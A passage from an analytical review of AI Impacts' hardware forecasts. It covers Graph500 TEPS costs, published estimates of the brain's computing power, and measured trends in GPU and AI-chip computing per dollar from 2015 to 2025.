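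| | 2015 estimate | Forecast for November 2025 | Rent of $2 per chip-hour | 2015 method, $40,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTEPS-hour | $0.26 | $0.0006 | $0.04 | $0.019 |
| Brain, low estimate | $4,700 | $11 | $720 | $340 |
| Brain, high estimate | $170,000 | $400 | $26,000 | $12,000 |
| Fall since 2015 | | about 420-fold | 6.5-fold | 14-fold |

The forecast cost would have been too low even if the chips were free. It implied that an H100 and its electricity would together cost about 3 cents an hour, which is slightly less than the electricity alone. The power figure is uncertain, but a higher one would make the error larger, and Graph500's main list gives 885 kilowatts for TSUBAME4.0.

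The slower trend was much more accurate. A tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years implies a 4.5-fold to 11-fold fall in cost from May 2015 to November 2025, close to the 6.5-fold and 14-fold falls calculated here. The early end of the forecast, 2022, was wrong, since hardware matching even the low brain estimate still cost several times $100 an hour in 2025. The late end, 2029, has not arrived, but by the 2015 costing method, hardware matching the high estimate would have to become about 120 times cheaper by then.

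The forecast failed mainly because FLOPS got cheaper much more slowly than the assumed tenfold every four years. The best price of TEPS did roughly follow the price of FLOPS, at least for the record machine. If an H100 reaches about 40 trillion FLOPS on the TOP500's test, the Dallas cluster scored about 1.25 GTEPS per trillion FLOPS, compared with about 1.5 for Sequoia.

Other machines don't fit the ratio. Based on June 2025 scores, Fugaku has a ratio of about 0.5 GTEPS per trillion FLOPS, and Frontier, an American supercomputer built mainly for arithmetic, has a ratio of about 0.02. Predicting Frontier's TEPS from its FLOPS with AI Impacts' conversion would have given an answer wrong by a factor of 45 to 90.

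Clusters built with H100s also score very differently. On Graph500's June 2025 list, the Dallas cluster scored about 31 GTEPS per H100 with half as many nodes as it used in November. NVIDIA's Eos cluster, running different software, scored about 12. MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, which has a version of the H100 with less memory, scored about 3.5. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, MareNostrum's performance would cost $0.57 per GTEPS-hour, more than Sequoia's did in 2015. Differences in software, networks and the size of the test graph can therefore outweigh a decade of cheaper hardware. Fugaku's score rose almost 50% between 2023 and 2025, though it was still the same machine.

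### Why small graphs give a different answer

Some single computers appear to have easily met the forecast. Tianhe-HNU, at Hunan University in China, scored 1,845 GTEPS on one node, and RAZIEL, in Haifa, scored 1,679. Ten computers as fast as Tianhe-HNU would match the low estimate for the brain, and about 350 would match the high one. The list does not include Tianhe-HNU's price, but by the 2015 method the computer would beat the forecast for November 2025 if it cost less than about $50,000.

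These scores come from much smaller graphs. Graph 500 describes a graph by its scale, the power of 2 that gives its number of nodes. Tianhe-HNU's graph had a scale of 26, or about 67 million nodes, and about 1.1 billion edges. By AI Impacts' count, the brain has at least 160,000 times as many synapses as that graph has edges. The graph in NVIDIA's record run had 2.2 trillion nodes and 35 trillion edges.

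A small graph is faster to search because it fits in faster memory. A program must track which nodes it has visited, and at one bit per node this takes about 8 megabytes for Tianhe-HNU's graph, which fits on the processor itself. For the graph in the record run, it takes about 275 gigabytes. That larger graph also has to be split across a thousand computers in the cluster, which must send one another messages throughout the search.

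Two results from similar hardware show the size of this effect. A computer with an IBM processor and an NVIDIA P100 chip scored 204 GTEPS at scale 26. The same type of machine scored 41.7 at scale 30, where the graph is 16 times larger. AI Impacts had expected the time per edge to rise with the logarithm of the number of edges, which would have meant an increase of about 13%. The time instead rose almost fivefold, probably because the larger graph no longer fitted in the chip's own memory. The logarithmic rule fails when a graph outgrows one kind of memory and has to use a slower one, though it may still work between two graphs that are both far too big for one machine.

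The benchmark also allows a shortcut that would not help a brain simulation. Partway through a search, most unvisited nodes have several neighbours that the program has already visited. The program can check each unvisited node's neighbours until it finds a visited one and skip the rest, instead of following every edge outward. The skipped edges still count towards the score. Several entries on Graph500's list are labelled "diropt", short for direction-optimising, the name of this method.

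Tianhe-HNU almost certainly skipped edges too. At four bytes per edge, reading them all would have required moving over 7 trillion bytes a second, far more than the main memory of an ordinary server can deliver. In a brain, each spike travels to all of a neuron's outgoing synapses, so a simulation that includes every connection has no such edges to skip. Improving this shortcut therefore lowers the cost of TEPS but not the cost of simulating a brain.

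Benchmark graphs have grown almost as large as the brain's network. Fugaku's June 2025 graph had about 141 trillion edges (scale 43), nearly 80% of AI Impacts' low estimate of the number of synapses in the brain. Fugaku has 4.9 petabytes of memory across 152,064 nodes to hold it.

The need for memory raises the cost of matching the low brain estimate most. The 360 H100s that match its 18 trillion TEPS would come in 45 nodes, with about 0.12 petabytes of memory in total if they are like those on Graph500's June list. A list of 180 trillion synapses takes up about 2.9 petabytes in the benchmark's standard format. Storing it would take about 1,070 nodes, or 8,600 chips, which would cost $17,000 an hour instead of $720 at $2 per chip-hour. A more compact format might cut this by a factor of two or three, but matching the low estimate would still cost thousands of dollars an hour.

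## How much computing the brain does

AI Impacts did little work of its own on how many FLOPS it would take to match a brain. Its *Brain performance in FLOPS* mostly collects other people's estimates, which run from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup>. The project had not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015, and it found some of the estimates implausible even at a glance. For its cost calculations it used a range of 10<sup>13.5</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPS, which was still too wide to be much use. Using that range, *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) estimated that a brain's worth of computing cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour.

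Much of the spread in the estimates arises because people were estimating different things. Some estimated how much computing it takes to do what the brain does by any method, and others how much it takes to copy the brain's own method. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a program that produces the right outputs by running the same internal processes as the brain, down to some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. A program that only has to match what the brain does can take shortcuts, so it may need far less computing than an emulation.

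### Scaling up from tasks that computers can do

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, calculated as follows:

- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image.
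- The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections.
- A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Carlsmith found that the brain is anywhere from 1,000 to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Starting from Moravec's billion instructions per second for the retina, that gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> for the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled getting 10<sup>13</sup> in the 1980s by scaling up by the number of neurons. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons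 in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold.

Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, about 1/30 of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess at 1/30 efficiency. This is weak support, because he gave no separate reason for that fraction. If the brain were 100 times more powerful than he thought, Kasparov's efficiency would only have to be 1/3,000, which is about as plausible.

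Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second allows 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so his estimate is of the computing needed to match the brain rather than emulate it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler applied similar reasoning to neural networks that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text. He compared the computing each network needed with the share of the brain that does similar work, and concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. In his individual comparisons, a machine of that speed had 10 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity, which would imply 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOPS for the brain.

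It is hard to know how much of the brain a task uses. Carlsmith tried a similar calculation with an image classifier that takes about 10<sup>9</sup> operations per image, or 10<sup>10</sup> a second at the speed people recognise pictures. He guessed that the part of the brain doing comparable work was between 1% of the primary visual cortex and 10% of the whole visual cortex. He also guessed that the classifier would need 10 to 1,000 times as much computing to match people at the task. He called these numbers "very made-up". They give estimates for the whole brain from 10<sup>13</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPS.

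### Counting synapses and copying neurons

Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain does about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second by assuming that each synapse does 200. Carlsmith reports that Kurzweil later explained a similar figure by assuming that a synapse takes five milliseconds to reset. The reset time sets a maximum rate, but most synapses act far less often. Replacing the 200 with AI Impacts' average of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second for the brain.

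Kurzweil's other estimates varied with what was being simulated. He got 10<sup>14</sup> from a program that locates sounds as the auditory system does, and 10<sup>15</sup> from a simulated patch of the cerebellum. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality, he gave an upper bound of 10<sup>19</sup>. This allows 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse, to cover interactions in the dendrites.

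Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked in 2008 what it would take to emulate a brain, and their answer depended on how much detail the emulation had to include. The participants in a workshop they held thought three levels most plausible:

| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When neurons fire and how strongly synapses pass the signal on | 10<sup>18</sup> |
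| Electrophysiology | Also the voltages and ion channels along each neuron's branches | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Metabolome | Also the chemicals involved in each cell's metabolism | 10<sup>25</sup> |

Their full list of estimates ran from 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS, for a model that treats neurons as populations, to 10<sup>43</sup>, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. The workshop is weak evidence for the middle of that list, because the poll was informal and Carlsmith suspected strong selection in who attended.

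Even the simplest of the three levels needs about 50 times Kurzweil's figure. One reason is that Sandberg and Bostrom's program updates everything at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. At 1,000 updates a second, simulating a brain with 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses takes 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> updates a second. That rate comes from how the program is written, not from anything in the brain. The figure of 10<sup>18</sup> may also contain an error. Carlsmith points out that the method used elsewhere in the same chart would multiply 10<sup>15</sup> components by 10 operations and 1,000 updates, giving 10<sup>19</sup>.

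### Converting communication into computation

AI Impacts' own contribution was to convert its TEPS estimate into FLOPS. The project divided the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS by 1.9, the median number of GTEPS per trillion FLOPS in its eight supercomputers:

18,000 / 1.9 ≈ 9,000 trillion FLOPS

640,000 / 1.9 ≈ 337,000 trillion FLOPS

The brain would therefore do 0.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 33.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS. Using the mean ratio, which AI Impacts put at 1.7, would raise both figures by about 12%.

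This works only if the brain has the same balance of communication and computation as those supercomputers, an assumption AI Impacts said it had not investigated. At 1.9 GTEPS per trillion FLOPS, a computer does about 500 arithmetic operations for every edge it follows. The conversion therefore allows the brain about 500 operations for every spike that crosses a synapse, a number based on the design of computers rather than on neuroscience. In the simplest model Carlsmith considers, a spike needs one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage.

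The ratio also varies between computers. Using Fugaku's ratio of about 0.5, the estimate for the brain would be 3.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS. Using Frontier's ratio of about 0.02, it would be 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 3.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPS. AI Impacts took its eight machines from the top of a list whose ranking favors fast communication, and it acknowledged that this might bias the ratio.

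Linking communication and computation makes some sense, since an efficient system needs some of each. But the right ratio for a brain could be far from the right ratio for a supercomputer. If the brain communicates more for each operation than a supercomputer does, as its large amount of wiring may suggest, the conversion overestimates the brain's FLOPS. Carlsmith mentioned estimates of this kind in the hope that others would develop them, but did not vet them.

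### Whether FLOPS is the right unit

A reader commented on AI Impacts' page that measuring a brain in FLOPS is like measuring intelligence by testing only working memory. The reader argued that brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, and that the computing power needed to imitate something is a poor guide to how much computing it does. For example, simulating a few large molecules surrounded by a couple of thousand others takes a powerful computer, while a cheap chip from the early 2000s can perfectly imitate the Z80, an old and simple processor. In the reader's view, nobody would conclude from this that the molecules do more meaningful computation than the Z80.

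Carlsmith replies that a useful estimate doesn't require the brain to do anything like floating-point arithmetic. He compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. One can ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job, even though it makes little sense to ask how many are "equivalent" to the steel bridge. Similarly, one can ask how many FLOPS would be enough to do the brain's tasks. The answer may be well above the minimum, since the brain, like the steel bridge, may use more resources than its job requires.

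This is a good answer for a forecaster, who needs to know how much hardware is enough. But it does not justify AI Impacts' habit of writing that the brain "performs" a certain number of FLOPS, which treats the figure as a fact about the brain.

The reader also complained that a FLOPS figure means little without a stated precision, and this problem remains. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for signals at a synapse, while ordinary floating-point numbers use 32 bits. R&D World warns that makers of AI chips often advertise speeds at low precision, which makes comparisons with traditional supercomputers misleading.

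A single computer can also score very differently on different tests. TOP500's *Highlights* (2025) lists El Capitan as the fastest supercomputer in June 2025, with 1.742 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS on the main test. That is more than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking neural network. On HPCG, a second test that depends more on memory, El Capitan scored 1.741 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, about a hundredth as much.

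Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors, not raw processing power. Carlsmith describes an earlier brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

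AI Impacts' separate estimate of the brain's storage, in *Information storage in the brain*, is 10 to 100 terabytes, the range that the writer Forrest Wickman had reported as the usual view among computational neuroscientists. The upper figure assumes 100 trillion synapses that store one byte each, which leaves no room to record which neurons each synapse connects. AI Impacts' own synapse count would have given 180 to 320 terabytes, but the project kept the lower range because it couldn't tell whether the neuroscientists disagreed about the number of synapses or about what each one stores. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports a later figure of about 1,000 terabytes from the Salk Institute.

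### Carlsmith's estimate and the work since

In his 2020 study, Carlsmith estimated how many FLOPS would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods, including scaling up estimates for the retina and visual cortex to the whole brain and inferring computation from communication within the brain.

Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that models the signals each cell sends to others and ignores whatever inside the cell doesn't affect those signals. Counting one operation for each spike that crosses a synapse gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS. He extended the range to 10<sup>17</sup>, which allows 100 operations per spike even at the highest spike count, to cover more complicated synapses, the process that determines whether a neuron fires, and learning. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar,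 for example, had allowed 40 operations for a synapse's response to a spike, because the effect on the receiving neuron changes over about 20 milliseconds. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarise that effect with little computation or leave it out.

Carlsmith's remaining method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Standard computer arithmetic erases bits, and Carlsmith calculated that the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> such operations a second, or about 10<sup>21</sup> if they use 8-bit numbers. In theory, a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. The brain might do so, which means this figure isn't a strict upper limit on what a computer would need to match it. Even so, several experts were confident that matching the brain would take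 far fewer operations than this.

Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Carlsmith, a philosopher, made these judgements without sampling experts systematically, and he suspected that those he spoke to leaned towards low numbers. He found the arguments for going below his main range stronger than those for going above it, but noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary.

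The experts' starting points also shaped their answers. Some started from simple models that had worked and wanted evidence that a brain needs anything more, while others started from the full biology of the cell and wanted evidence that a model could leave anything out. Better data may not be enough to settle the disagreement. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and manipulate every part of it, the methods did not produce a meaningful description of how it processes information.

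Simulating a simple animal would be a more direct test. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 no simulation behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm could reproduce specific behaviours, and simplified simulations on large clusters of graphics chips were approaching the scale of a human brain. They still consider it unresolved which biological details an emulation needs.

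The range for emulating the brain has not narrowed since Sandberg and Bostrom gave 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPS in 2008. The range for matching what the brain does has narrowed to about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, if one accepts Carlsmith's reasoning. Most of that narrowing came from separating the two questions and using realistic firing rates instead of the around 100 spikes a second that many earlier authors had assumed. AI Impacts' upper figure of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPS, and the corresponding cost of $700 billion an hour, matter to a forecaster only if human-level AI is built by copying the brain down to its chemistry.

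## How fast computing was getting cheaper

AI Impacts estimated how fast computing was getting cheaper three times. In 2015 it found that computing per dollar grew tenfold every four years, the rate its TEPS forecast relied on. Its 2017 study found slower growth, tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Its 2019 study, published in March 2020, gave separate rates for three kinds of arithmetic, with a tenfold gain taking from 5 to 17 years. The 5-year rate has been closest for AI chips, which have improved at a rate of about tenfold every six years since 2023.

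The choice of rate matters most to a forecaster who needs a large gain:

| Estimate | Yearly gain per dollar | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 review | 78% | 4 years | 12 years |
| 2017 study, measured speed | 21% | 12 years | 36 years |
| 2019 study, single precision | 15% | 17 years | 51 years |
| 2019 study, half precision | 26% | 10 years | 30 years |
| 2019 study, half-precision multiply-add | 58% | 5 years | 15 years |

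### The 2015 review

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four existing collections of data. The economist William Nordhaus had compiled the longest, which went back to clerks adding by hand. In a later version, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he measured 187 devices in one unit, the ability to add twenty 32-bit numbers in a second. (A bit is one binary digit, and 32 of them hold a number of about nine decimal digits.) He rated early machines by how quickly they added and multiplied, with extra credit for longer numbers, and recent ones by benchmark programs. He thought the usual measure, millions of instructions per second (MIPS), was misleading because some instructions do much more work than others.

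Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation included a second history, in both MIPS and FLOPS per dollar. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) provided a third, in MIPS per dollar. The fourth was a Wikipedia table of the cheapest hardware that could reach one GFLOPS, or a billion FLOPS. These are the times each gave for a tenfold gain per dollar:

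| Data | Unit | Long run | Most recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard operations | 5 years | 4 years (1980s and 1990s) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 5.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS | 7.7 years | No estimate |
| MIRI | MIPS | 5 years | 4 years (2000 to 2014) |
| Wikipedia | FLOPS | 4 years | 3 years (1997 to 2015) |

AI Impacts called the Wikipedia table dubious. Many entries had no citation, and AI Impacts could not confirm the 2015 price in half an hour of searching. That price was less than a tenth of any price it had found on its own. The table also had only two entries from before 1990. For the long-run trend in FLOPS, AI Impacts therefore relied on Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 7.7 years.

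The recent rates agree well, but they are weaker evidence than they look because Nordhaus and MIRI both drew heavily on data that Hans Moravec had collected. Nordhaus found some of Moravec's figures inaccurate and began checking them all against original sources, while AI Impacts postponed its own check.

Only MIRI and Wikipedia had data after 2002. MIRI's figures appeared to drop sharply in the last few years, and AI Impacts distrusted Wikipedia's. The four-year rate was therefore least certain for the decade before 2015, the period that matters most to a forecaster. MIRI described the trend as still exponential but doubted how long it would last, partly because of "dark silicon", the growing share of a chip that must stay off to keep the rest from overheating.

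### The 2017 study

Forecasters of AI often assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its earlier rate, so AI Impacts checked whether it had. Grace (2017) explained why this needed better data. When a trend covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, each point can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without obscuring the trend, but over a few years a much smaller error can hide all the progress.

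AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) looked at graphics processing units (GPUs) because they cost less per FLOPS than ordinary processors, supercomputers or rented machines. Manufacturers first made GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit neural networks, which need many simple calculations at once.

AI Impacts took launch prices and theoretical peak speeds from Wikipedia. Manufacturers calculate peak speed from a chip's design, and real programs run slower. On a chart of these figures, the best ratio of speed to price had grown about threefold in eight years at the slowest and tenfold in ten years at the fastest. The estimate of 10 to 16 years for a tenfold improvement comes from these two rates.

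AI Impacts also used archived copies of the list of best-value GPUs on Passmark, a website that publishes benchmark results and prices. Each copy showed what the chips cost on that date. The highest scores appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors, so AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 instead. That score doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years.

The best evidence for the slower rate is that the two methods agreed, even though one used launch prices and calculated speeds and the other used current prices and measured speeds. Neither showed a slowdown between 2011 and 2017, so either any change from the four-year rate came earlier or the older histories measured something different.

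AI Impacts warned that its data were poor. Some sources gave "FLOPS" without saying how they had measured them, and two benchmarks gave substantially different results for the same machines at different times. The researchers found mistakes by checking calculations whose results they didn't believe. They pointed out that this tends to miss errors that make results look believable. That bias probably doesn't explain the slower rate, since the researchers knew the four-year figure and had no obvious reason to find twelve years more believable.

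AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) first put GPUs at about $3 per GFLOPS. A November 2017 update put them at $0.03 to $0.30, which is 10 to 100 times cheaper. If prices had fallen tenfold every 12 years, they would have dropped by only about 40% in that time. AI Impacts attributed the gap to error and noise but could not find the cause, and it kept $3 as its upper limit. An error in the price level need not affect a trend within a single dataset, but it makes comparisons between datasets risky.

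Grace also noticed that the 2017 prices were often much lower than the old trends predicted, even though the new trend was slower. She suggested there might have been an unmeasured period of faster growth. The move from ordinary processors to GPUs could explain some of the gap. MIRI's data appeared to include only ordinary processors, and the cheapest one AI Impacts found in 2017 cost $0.71 per GFLOPS, about 2 to 24 times as much as a GPU. Someone who switched to GPUs got that saving all at once, and it would not show up in a price trend for either kind of chip.

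It is still unclear when improvement in ordinary processors slowed. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used SPEC, a standard set of tests, to extend Nordhaus's work to 2022. They concluded that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s and fell more slowly after that. They had chosen 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years when the rate could change, so their analysis can't date the slowdown precisely. Their results also don't support a tenfold gain per dollar every four years. By their measure, processors became about 100 times faster after 2000, or roughly tenfold every 11 years, so processor prices would also have had to fall enormously to reach the four-year rate.

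### The 2019 study

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), mainly the work of Asya Bergal, measured three kinds of arithmetic separately. Single precision uses 32 bits for each number and half precision uses 16. Half precision is less exact but faster to process, and it is exact enough for most neural networks. The third kind, the fused multiply-add, multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Neural networks do this constantly, and NVIDIA had recently added circuits, called Tensor Cores, just for this operation.

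Bergal collected 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark, covering 2011 to early 2020, and combined them with published peak speeds. She removed the cheapest 5% of prices in each short period, because some offers were for only one or a few chips, and fitted a trend to the cheapest that remained. At the fitted rates, a tenfold fall in the price of the same peak speed would take about 17 years in single precision, 10 in half precision and 4.5 for half-precision multiply-adds, the last of which AI Impacts rounded to 5.

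The 95% confidence interval for single precision was narrow, from 16.3 to 18.1 years, but it reflects only how well the prices fit a line. All the prices came from Passmark, which appeared to take them from just three online shops and did not record how many chips were for sale. AI Impacts didn't know whether companies that buy in bulk paid similar prices, and those companies matter most for AI.

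Launch prices gave faster rates of 12.5, 8 and 4 years. Part of the difference in single precision arose because the launch prices went back to 2007. Starting them in 2011 raised the figure from 12.5 years to 13.5. AI Impacts could not explain the rest. It preferred the shop prices because launch prices miss the discounts on older chips. In early 2011, the best shop price was already somewhat lower than the best launch price, so it had less far to fall.

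Prices rose in 2017, probably because people were buying GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. To check whether this had distorted the results, AI Impacts also calculated the trends up to the end of 2016. For single precision, the time for a tenfold gain hardly changed, at 16 years. For half precision, the project reported that prices had fallen by 14% a year, giving a tenfold gain in about 8 years. At 14% a year, a tenfold gain would take about 15 years, so one of the two numbers is wrong. The half precision trend was weak evidence in any case, because it used only two years of data.

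AI Impacts suspected that half precision was improving quickly because it was "catching up" as manufacturers gave it more space on the chip. The figures for multiply-adds fit this explanation. A tenfold gain every 4.5 years multiplies computing per dollar by about 13 over the five years to 2020, while the single-precision rate only doubles it, so something else must have contributed a factor of six or seven. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research institute Epoch AI, found that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, which are specialised circuits, was on average about 8 times as fast as single precision on the same chip. Most of the gain in multiply-adds could therefore have come from adding tensor cores, which a manufacturer can do only once.

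Epoch AI objected that the multiply-add trend rested on nine data points, too few to give a reliable rate.

### Costs and chips left out

Readers objected that a chip's price is only part of what an AI developer pays for computing, which also requires electricity, a data centre and skilled staff. AI Impacts acknowledged leaving out running costs. In 2015 it had estimated that three years of electricity added about 13% to the price of a processor, and that a complete server cost about 36% more than the processors inside it.

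These costs change the trend only if they rise or fall at a different rate from chip prices. In Epoch AI's 2023 figures for single precision, the computing per dollar of AI chips doubled every 2.1 years, while the computing per watt doubled every 3.0 years. Electricity is therefore becoming a larger share of the total cost, and including it would make progress look slightly slower. One critic expected the opposite, that the energy needed for each calculation would fall faster than the price of the chip.

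The other main objection was that AI Impacts had left out chips made specially for AI, such as Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs. The project had looked at TPUs but found them expensive. In early 2018 Google rented out a 180-trillion-FLOPS TPU for $6.50 an hour. Over three years, that comes to about $0.95 per GFLOPS, roughly 3 to 30 times the price per GFLOPS of buying a GPU. A commenter suggested that Google's speed figure was for calculations on lower-precision numbers, then withdrew the suggestion. AI Impacts replied that it was still confused, because people seemed to consider TPUs much better than other chips. It guessed that Google charged customers far more than a TPU cost Google.

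Later figures support that guess. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought about 2.5 times as much computing as a dollar spent on NVIDIA's GB300. The comparison favours Google, because Epoch values TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include NVIDIA's profit. Forecasters therefore have to decide whose costs to count, since a company that designs its own chips can get computing far more cheaply than one that has to rent them.

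### Measurements since 2020

Epoch AI combined two collections of GPU data to get 470 models released between 2006 and 2021. In single precision, computing per dollar rose tenfold every 8.2 years, about twice as fast as in Bergal's main estimate. One reason is that Epoch AI fitted its trend to all the chips, not just the best-value ones. When it used only the best-value chip in each month, a tenfold rise took 9.8 years (with an interval of 8.5 to 11.7), which is close to the fast end of AI Impacts' 2017 range.

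For 26 chips that researchers had used to train well-known AI systems, the figure was 6.9 years. This may not mean that such chips improved faster, since the interval ran from 5.1 to 10.4 years and Epoch AI suggested that laboratories might have been spending more to get better chips.

Half precision improved at about the same rate as single precision in this dataset, at 7.6 years. This seems to contradict Bergal, but the dataset excluded tensor cores, and without them a chip's 16-bit and 32-bit speeds tend to rise together.

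Manufacturers have since added support for even shorter number formats. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, AI chips were on average 13 times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers as in single precision, and 18 times as fast with 4-bit ones. NVIDIA's H100 was about 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as in single precision. Single-precision speed had been doubling every 2.3 years, so a 13-fold gain equals about eight and a half years of progress at that rate. Not every program can use the shorter formats, because training often needs more exact numbers. Single precision is still a common measure. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses it, with a note that modern training usually runs faster at lower precision.

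In its newest estimate, Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both, so using shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise the score. Epoch AI then divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter by the amount spent on them.

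On this measure, computing per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation from early 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 5.8 years, with a 90% interval of about 4.5 to 7.5 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave 49% in November 2026.

Three years is a short period for a trend that moves in jumps. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up to roughly a doubling every year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Comparing the first and last quarters without fitting a trend gives a tenfold gain every 6.9 years. A comparison over a longer period gives a similar rate. The GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so it offers about 37 times as much computing per dollar, which is a tenfold gain every 5.7 years.

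These are all peak speeds. Epoch AI notes that training a neural network typically uses between 20% and 70% of a chip's peak. One reason is that the rate at which AI chips can move data to and from memory has grown more slowly than their arithmetic speed. It rose only tenfold in 14 years, which helps explain why the price of TEPS fell much more slowly than the price of AI arithmetic.

The comparison from 2016 to 2025 gives a direct test of AI Impacts' rates:

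| Rate | Predicted gain per dollar over nine years |
|---|---|
| 2015 review | 180-fold |
| 2017 study, 10 to 16 years | 4-fold to 8-fold |
| 2019 study, single precision | 3-fold |
| 2019 study, half precision | 8-fold |
| 2019 study, half-precision multiply-add | 63-fold |
| Actual, P100 to GB300 | 37-fold |

The 2019 study was the most accurate, but only for a reader who picked the multiply-add rate. The study's data already covered the first four of these years, so the growth since 2023 is the fairer test. The 5-year rate also comes closest to the measured 5.8 years on that test. The 2015 rate was too fast. The 2017 rate was a reasonable estimate for single precision but much too slow for the arithmetic that AI came to use.

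The 5-year rate was partly lucky, since AI Impacts based it on a few chips and a change it thought might be temporary. The change lasted because manufacturers kept improving AI arithmetic ahead of everything else. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300, does 80 trillion single-precision operations a second, compared with 67 trillion for the H200 of 2024. If the Blackwell Ultra costs over a fifth more than the H200, a dollar now buys less single-precision computing than it did a year earlier.

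## When hardware would match a human worker

AI Impacts twice estimated when human-level hardware would arrive. In April 2015, Grace combined five existing estimates of the brain's computing power with the current price of computing and got dates from about 2009 to 2055. In December 2017, the project used its own estimate of the brain's computing power and a slower fall in prices, and estimated a 30% chance that hardware had already reached human level. Hardware has since passed most of the range in the 2017 calculation. Neither calculation included the cost of training a mind as well as running it.

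### The 2015 dates

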